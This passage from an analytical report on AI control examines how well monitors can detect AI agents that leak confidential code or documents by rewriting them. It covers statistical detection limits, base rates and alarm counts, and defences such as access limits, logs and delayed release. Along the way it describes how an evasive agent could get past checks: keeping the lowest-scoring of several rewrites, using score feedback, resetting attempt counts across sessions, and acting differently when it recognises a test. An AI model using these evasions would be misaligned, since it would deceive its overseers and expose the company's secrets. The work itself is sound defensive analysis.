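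Labels also protect only labelled data. FIDES normally treats the user's message as public, so if a manager pastes the Leeds memo into a request, the agent may pass it on unless someone has set a different label. Copies create a similar gap. If a colleague summarises the memo in a group chat that the whole company can read, FIDES would probably label the summary according to the chat's members, and FlowSeal might not match it to the registered memo. To close this gap, a company would need to find paraphrases of its secrets in its own files before an agent reads them.

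The record may also omit some of the ways data can leave. In one of Ghosh's runs, only the operating system's counter picked up an attempt to use the network, probably an automatic check for software updates. A company can reduce this risk by cutting off the network and allowing only the tools it logs. But it still can't detect when an employee reads the agent's summary of the Leeds memo at work and types the main points into a private account at home.

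## Limits of detection and the arms race for AI control

When no record shows how an output was produced, a monitor has to judge it by its contents. The monitor must then distinguish rewrites of the original from independent work on the same task, and there is a mathematical limit to how well any monitor can do that.

### The best possible detector

The limit depends on how much rewrites differ, as a group, from independent works. Statisticians measure this by total variation distance, or TV. For any set of possible outputs, the share of rewrites that fall into it can differ from the share of independent works that do, and TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if no output could belong to both.

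Suppose late-fee functions come in three designs, and the monitor has nothing but the design to go by:

| Design | Rewrites of `late_fee` | Independent functions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of if statements | 30% | 50% |
| Table of rates | 50% | 30% |
| Single formula | 20% | 20% |

A monitor that flags every table of rates catches 50% of the rewrites but also flags 30% of the independent functions. This 20-point difference is the largest between the two groups, so their total variation distance (TV) is 0.2.

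*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* derives a limit on AUC from this distance. The proof concerns human and AI-written text but holds for any two groups. Whatever threshold a monitor uses, the outputs it flags form a set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV:

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Now plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. AUC is the area under this curve, inside a square with sides of length 1. The highest curve the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees, and reaches the top of the square where the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. Only a triangle in the corner lies above it, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives the bound:

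AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For the late-fee functions, the bound is 0.68. The best monitor for that table actually reaches 0.62. A TV of 0.5 allows an AUC of up to 0.875, which looks respectable, but the inequality is much stricter about detection at a low false-positive rate:

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most copies a monitor can catch at a false-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
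| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Nobody has measured the total variation distance (TV) between rewrites and independent works. A successful detector would set a lower bound on it, since an AUC of 0.9 is possible only if TV is at least 0.55. A failed detector shows much less. Moumoula and colleagues got an AUC of 0.45 using imported libraries, which shows that imports didn't help, but some other feature of the code might.

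The distance also depends on who produces the innocent work. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that human writing has no single distribution, and compares two studies of AI-text detectors. In one, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. In the other, detectors built for one standardised exam separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. A company that monitors its own agents has a hard version of this problem because the same model writes both the copies and the permitted work, so the company can't tell them apart by differences in style between writers.

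A better algorithm can bring a monitor closer to the bound but never past it. To exceed the bound, the monitor needs more evidence, such as a trustworthy record of which files the agent opened. It can then compare outputs together with their records, and the total variation distance (TV) between those combinations can be close to 1 even when the outputs alone look the same.

### What more passages add

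A monitor may also have many passages from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, arguing that detection is almost always possible with enough samples because small differences add up.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient, or BC, makes this easy to calculate. For each possible passage, multiply its probability among rewrites (*p*) by its probability among independent works (*q*), take the square root, and add up the results:

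BC = Σ √(p × q)

The coefficient is 1 if the two groups are identical and 0 if they have no passage in common. TV is always at least 1 − BC. For independent passages, the coefficients multiply, so *n* similar passages have a coefficient of BCⁿ.

If the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 0.95 for a single passage, the total variation distance (TV) is between 0.05 and 0.31, so one passage is weak evidence. For 50 independent passages, BC is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so TV is at least 0.92. At the best threshold, the miss rate and the false-positive rate then add up to at most 8%.

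The number of passages a monitor needs grows with 1/TV², so a rewriter who halves the total variation distance (TV) quadruples that number. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If scores follow bell curves, a second passage of the same quality should raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. In another test, paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones.

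Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples are often not independent, since sentences in one document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. Chakraborty and colleagues also cover dependent samples, and their formula then requires more of them. A common rule of thumb from survey statistics gives an idea of how many. If the correlation between any two of *n* passages is *r*, they are worth about this many independent ones:

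n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 50 passages and a correlation of 0.1, that is only 8.5. The guarantee on TV falls from 0.92 to roughly 0.35.

Pooling evidence across passages helps less when the passages are correlated. Fifty functions from one rewritten program are likely to be correlated, because an agent that chooses a new architecture at the start uses it throughout the program. Pooling also assumes that all the passages have the same origin. If an agent hides one copied function among 49 original ones, the other 49 add noise. Pooling helps most when an agent leaks a large amount of material over many separate tasks.

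### Rare copies and false alarms

Even a detector with good error rates can be almost useless if copying is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 outputs, 10 of which are disguised copies, and the detector catches 70% of copies:

| False-positive rate | Real copies flagged | Innocent outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
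| 0.01% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the first row means 168 hours of work and the last row less than three. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of software that looks for break-ins more than the share of attacks detected does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

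A company can't achieve the results in the last row just by raising the threshold, because that also lowers the share of copies it catches. Catching 70% of copies at a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires a TV of about 0.7. With a TV of 0.2, no detector could catch more than about 20% at that rate.

Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. A company would have to test about 30,000 innocent outputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. A rate measured on one collection of documents may not hold for another. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), vendors of AI-text detectors advertise false-positive rates below 1%. Two of these detectors flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 9% and 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some researchers may have used AI to write the recent abstracts,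 so nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong. A company whose employees and agents work on the same documents would have the same difficulty labelling its test data.

Limiting checks to outputs that are more likely to be copies is often easier than building a better detector. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs come from sessions in which the agent opened restricted material, and all 10 copies are among them. If the monitor uses access records to check only those 1,000, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 7 copies and about 10 innocent outputs. Achieving the same precision across all 100,000 outputs would require a false-positive rate a hundred times lower. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an agent that has opened a restricted file is probably working on the same subject, so its innocent outputs will resemble the file more than average.

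### Repeated attempts

An agent that can try again needs to succeed only once. If a detector catches 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts evades detection is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten attempts.

However, attempts to disguise the same text are not usually independent. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI-written passages and checked them with one of OpenAI's trained detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught about 92% of the passages after one paraphrase. The researchers then made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one the detector scored lowest. The detector still caught 80% of these, compared with the 43% (0.92¹⁰) expected if the attempts had been independent. Some passages evidently stayed recognisable however often the researchers paraphrased them.

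Choosing the paraphrase with the lowest score worked much better against a watermark. Five rounds of paraphrasing reduced detection from 99.8% to below 20%, and choosing the lowest-scoring version from those rounds reduced it to 4.0%.

Choosing the best of several attempts also takes little time for whole programs, because the similarity score varies so much between identical runs. In 16 of the 18 combinations of agent and project that Moumoula and colleagues tested, at least one of three ground-up rewrites both scored below 25% on JPlag and passed the behavioural tests. Three rewrites took about four hours of agent time on average, including repairs.

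One defence is to withhold the scores. An agent that receives a score after every attempt can keep the edits that lower the score and undo the rest, approaching the threshold in small steps. If it learns only whether the monitor blocked the message, it can't tell which failed attempts came closest to passing. If it learns nothing until the session is over, it can't use the result at all. But withholding the score of an open-source tool such as JPlag does little good if the agent can run its own copy. The company therefore needs to keep something else secret, such as a detector trained on the company's own documents.

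Another defence is to count attempts and stop the agent after a certain number of flags. The right number is a compromise, because honest agents also trigger false alarms. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of attempts at copying and has a false-positive rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent:

| Flags before the company stops an agent | Chance that a persistent agent gets a copy out | Chance of stopping an honest agent within 100 outputs |
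|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 19% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 0% |

The count of attempts has to cover every session and account that could be part of the same leak. Otherwise the agent, or the person directing it, can reset the count by switching to a new session or account. A monitor can't rely on similarity to link attempts, since two rewrites of the same program usually look very different. It is safer to count by recipient and by which restricted files the agent has opened.

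A company can also vary its detectors. Suppose an agent has learned to get past detector A every time, while detector B would still catch 70% of its rewrites. Running B on a random half of the outputs catches 35% of the rewrites, and the agent can't tell which outputs B will check. If B costs little to run, the company should run both detectors on everything. Random checks make more sense for expensive methods, such as running two programs side by side or asking an expert to compare documents. Random checks work less well if rewriting that gets past A also gets past B, as *Adversarial Paraphrasing* found for several detectors of AI-written text.

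### Combining checks

Suppose one check misses 30% of copies and another misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 6% of copies get past both checks, but if the weaker check misses every copy that the better one misses, 20% get past both.

A company also has to decide whether one flag is enough or both checks must agree. If each check has a false-positive rate of 1%, the results are:

| Rule | Copies missed if errors are independent | Possible range of misses | False-positive rate if errors are independent |
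|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either check does | 6% | 0–20% | 2% |
| Flag only if both do | 44% | 30–50% | 0.01% |

For the 100,000 outputs above, requiring both flags would produce about 6 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 36% of the alarms would be real. Accepting either flag would catch 9 of the 10 copies but add nearly 2,000 false alarms.

Evidence suggests that two AI-text detectors can raise false alarms independently but still miss the same texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combined a trained classifier with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, to estimate how much of the web AI has written. On 1.77 million human-written pages, the two detectors' false positives were practically independent, with a correlation of −0.002. On AI-written text, the detectors tended to catch and miss the same items. Accepting a flag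 from either detector would therefore catch fewer AI texts than if their misses were independent, while requiring both flags would catch more than if they were independent, with hardly any false alarms. The study left out another commercial detector because its errors were too similar to the classifier's.

Copy detectors may not be so fortunate with false alarms, because an independent program for the same task could trigger several checks at once.

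A second check also misses some of the same rewrites as the first when both depend on the same traces. Moumoula and colleagues counted how many rewrites kept more of the original's distinctive facts than an independent program for the same task did. Of the 25 rewrites that scored above 15% similarity on JPlag, 12 kept more, compared with only 3 of the 11 that scored below 6%. Checking for these facts therefore helped least with the rewrites that JPlag had missed.

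A log of the files an agent opened fails for different reasons than a similarity check does, so it complements that check better than a second one with the same weaknesses would. The log and the similarity check would both miss a rewrite of something the model had learned in training.

### Who pays for each round

Each improvement in code plagiarism detection has prompted a new disguise, most recently rewriting by AI, against which even Nocte gained little.

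Maisch and colleagues consider a detector adequate as long as beating it takes more effort than doing the assignment honestly. An agent that rewrites a confidential program spends far less effort than people spent developing the program, so by this standard the detectors are no longer adequate.

In each round of the arms race, a company has to develop a new check, test it for false alarms and run it on every output, while the rewriter pays only to disguise the copies. If a check costs one cent per output, checking 100,000 outputs costs $1,000. With the same money, the rewriter could spend $100 disguising each of 10 copies.

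A more aggressive defence can also cause more false alarms. Shill and Nandi tried two tables for turning look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. The larger table removed 98% of the substituted letters and the smaller one 62%. But the larger table also changed letters in untouched human texts, so four of nine detectors raised more false alarms on them. The smaller table caused no such increase.

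Detectors have partly caught up with older paraphrasers such as DIPPER, but Shill and Nandi cite newer tools built to evade detection. Against one that was trained by trial and error, detectors caught an average of only 0.1% of texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A company that stores everything its agents send can check the archive again whenever a better detector appears, so a rewriter who wants to stay undetected has to get past future detectors as well as the current one. If the company finds a copy a year later, it can still warn the people affected and stop using the agent, though it can't make the material secret again. The prospect of discovery may deter a human contractor, but there is less reason to expect it to deter an AI agent.

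### Whether stronger models help both sides equally

A stronger model can make a better monitor. It can read a whole program, notice that two functions share an odd mistake, and distinguish meanings that an embedding blurs together. This brings the monitor closer to the limit set by TV, but a stronger rewriter can lower that limit by producing versions that look more like independent work. If rewriters improved until TV reached zero, even a perfect monitor would do no better than chance.

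The evidence that stronger models lower total variation distance (TV) is weak. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it shrank as the models grew. To make the calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards most of what a text contains. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and because the test concerned AI authorship, it doesn't show whether larger models are better at disguising a particular source.

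The company and the agent have different advantages. The company has the original, so its monitor can check for specific details, and the company can use a stronger model for the monitor than for the agent. The agent has information about what it copied and can work on a single document for hours, while the monitor may have to assess thousands of outputs a day.

### How much of the original has to survive

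A rewrite is useful only if it keeps what was valuable in the original, which limits how much an agent can change. Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate texts that DIPPER had paraphrased. The raters judged that a text had kept all or nearly all of its content in 70% of ratings after one round of paraphrasing and in 61% after five rounds.

Repeated paraphrasing can introduce factual errors. In one example, a model repeatedly paraphrased a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team, which had beaten Bulgaria and Greece and was due to play Wales in Aberystwyth. By the third round, the team had become Northern Ireland and the opponents it had beaten had become Spain and Scotland. By the fourth, the match had moved to Cardiff. Someone who sold confidential information in that state would be giving the buyer false details. However, the paraphrasing models were from 2023, and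 a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

The surviving value also identifies the source only if nobody else could have known it. Only the company knew that the Leeds plant closes on 14 March, so an independent text would almost never include that fact. A text that does is strong evidence of a leak, however the agent phrases it. The logic of `late_fee`, by contrast, is in the bank's brochure, so an agent can keep everything useful in the function without leaving any trace that an independent programmer wouldn't also leave.

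Detection should therefore work best for secrets unique to the original and worst for work that others could redo. Copying such work can still cause serious harm, since a copied program may save a competitor years of development, but it gives the competitor less information that it couldn't have found on its own.

This reasoning is incomplete, because a recipient may not need the secret itself. The advice to the Leeds plant's supplier about its contract is nearly as useful as the closing date, and an independent adviser might well have given the same advice.

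### The optimistic case and the pessimistic case

On the optimistic view, most disguised copying will come from agents that are trying to finish a task and won't adjust their rewrites to evade a detector. A company could then measure how well its monitor catches such copies and expect similar results in use. The company also holds the originals and the logs, and it can limit an agent to one or two attempts. Commercial detectors of AI-written text can achieve low error rates on familiar material. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two of them had very low false-positive rates on university application essays from before ChatGPT, when only essays labelled as fully AI-written were counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" essays and accepted less confident verdicts, one detector's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

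On a pessimistic view, detectors will mostly flag innocent work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested two detectors on abstracts that people had written and an AI had edited within the rules. One flagged 64–80% of them and the other 38–49%. The same detectors caught almost none of the abstracts that an AI had written in full and an evasion tool had then rewritten. A monitor for copies could fail in the same way, by flagging agents that openly summarise a permitted report and missing the one that has reworked a secret until its score is low. The problem is worse when copying is rare, because a security team that has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

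The optimistic and pessimistic views are mostly about different agents. The evidence supports cautious optimism about detecting copying that nobody meant to hide, at least where the original is long or contains unusual facts. The pessimistic view is better supported for an agent that deliberately evades its monitor. No method that compares outputs has held up in a published test against a rewriter who could keep adjusting to the method and didn't need to preserve unusual details.

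### Access, logs and delay

AI control has to account for agents that deliberately disguise what they copy, so a company shouldn't rely on similarity scores for safety. Plagiarism and security research points instead to measures that work before or during the copying.

Limiting access is the most dependable safeguard, because an agent can't copy a file it has never had, unless its model learned the contents in training. It also improves the other checks. When fewer sessions involve restricted material, a monitor has fewer outputs to examine, and a larger share of them are real copies. But an agent without the billing code can't fix the billing system. A company can give it the files for that task and block messages to outsiders during the same session, as FIDES does with labels.

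Logs supply evidence of origin that an output may lack. Schnell recommends preserving evidence while the work is under way, since investigators may not be able to get more from the finished text. A good log also helps a company test whether an agent used a restricted file. Suppose the agent's report contains a suspicious detail and the log shows that it had opened the file. The company can give the same agent the same task 30 times without the file. If the detail never comes up, the chance of the agent producing it without the file is probably below 10%. This works only if the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

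Delaying release makes several of the other defences practical. If outputs wait for a day, the agent gets no quick feedback on its attempts. The monitor can pool passages from the whole day and run slow checks, such as comparing how two programs behave, and people have time to read the few outputs that matter most. A day's delay is normal for publishing source code but would be too long for a customer service chat. A company could therefore delay only the outputs that it can't take back and that come from sessions with access to restricted material.

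Similarity scores still help decide which of those outputs people should read first, but an output from such a session shouldn't go out just because its score is low. Even these measures may leave too much risk for material whose loss would be very serious, and the company would do better to keep that material away from any agent that can communicate with outsiders.
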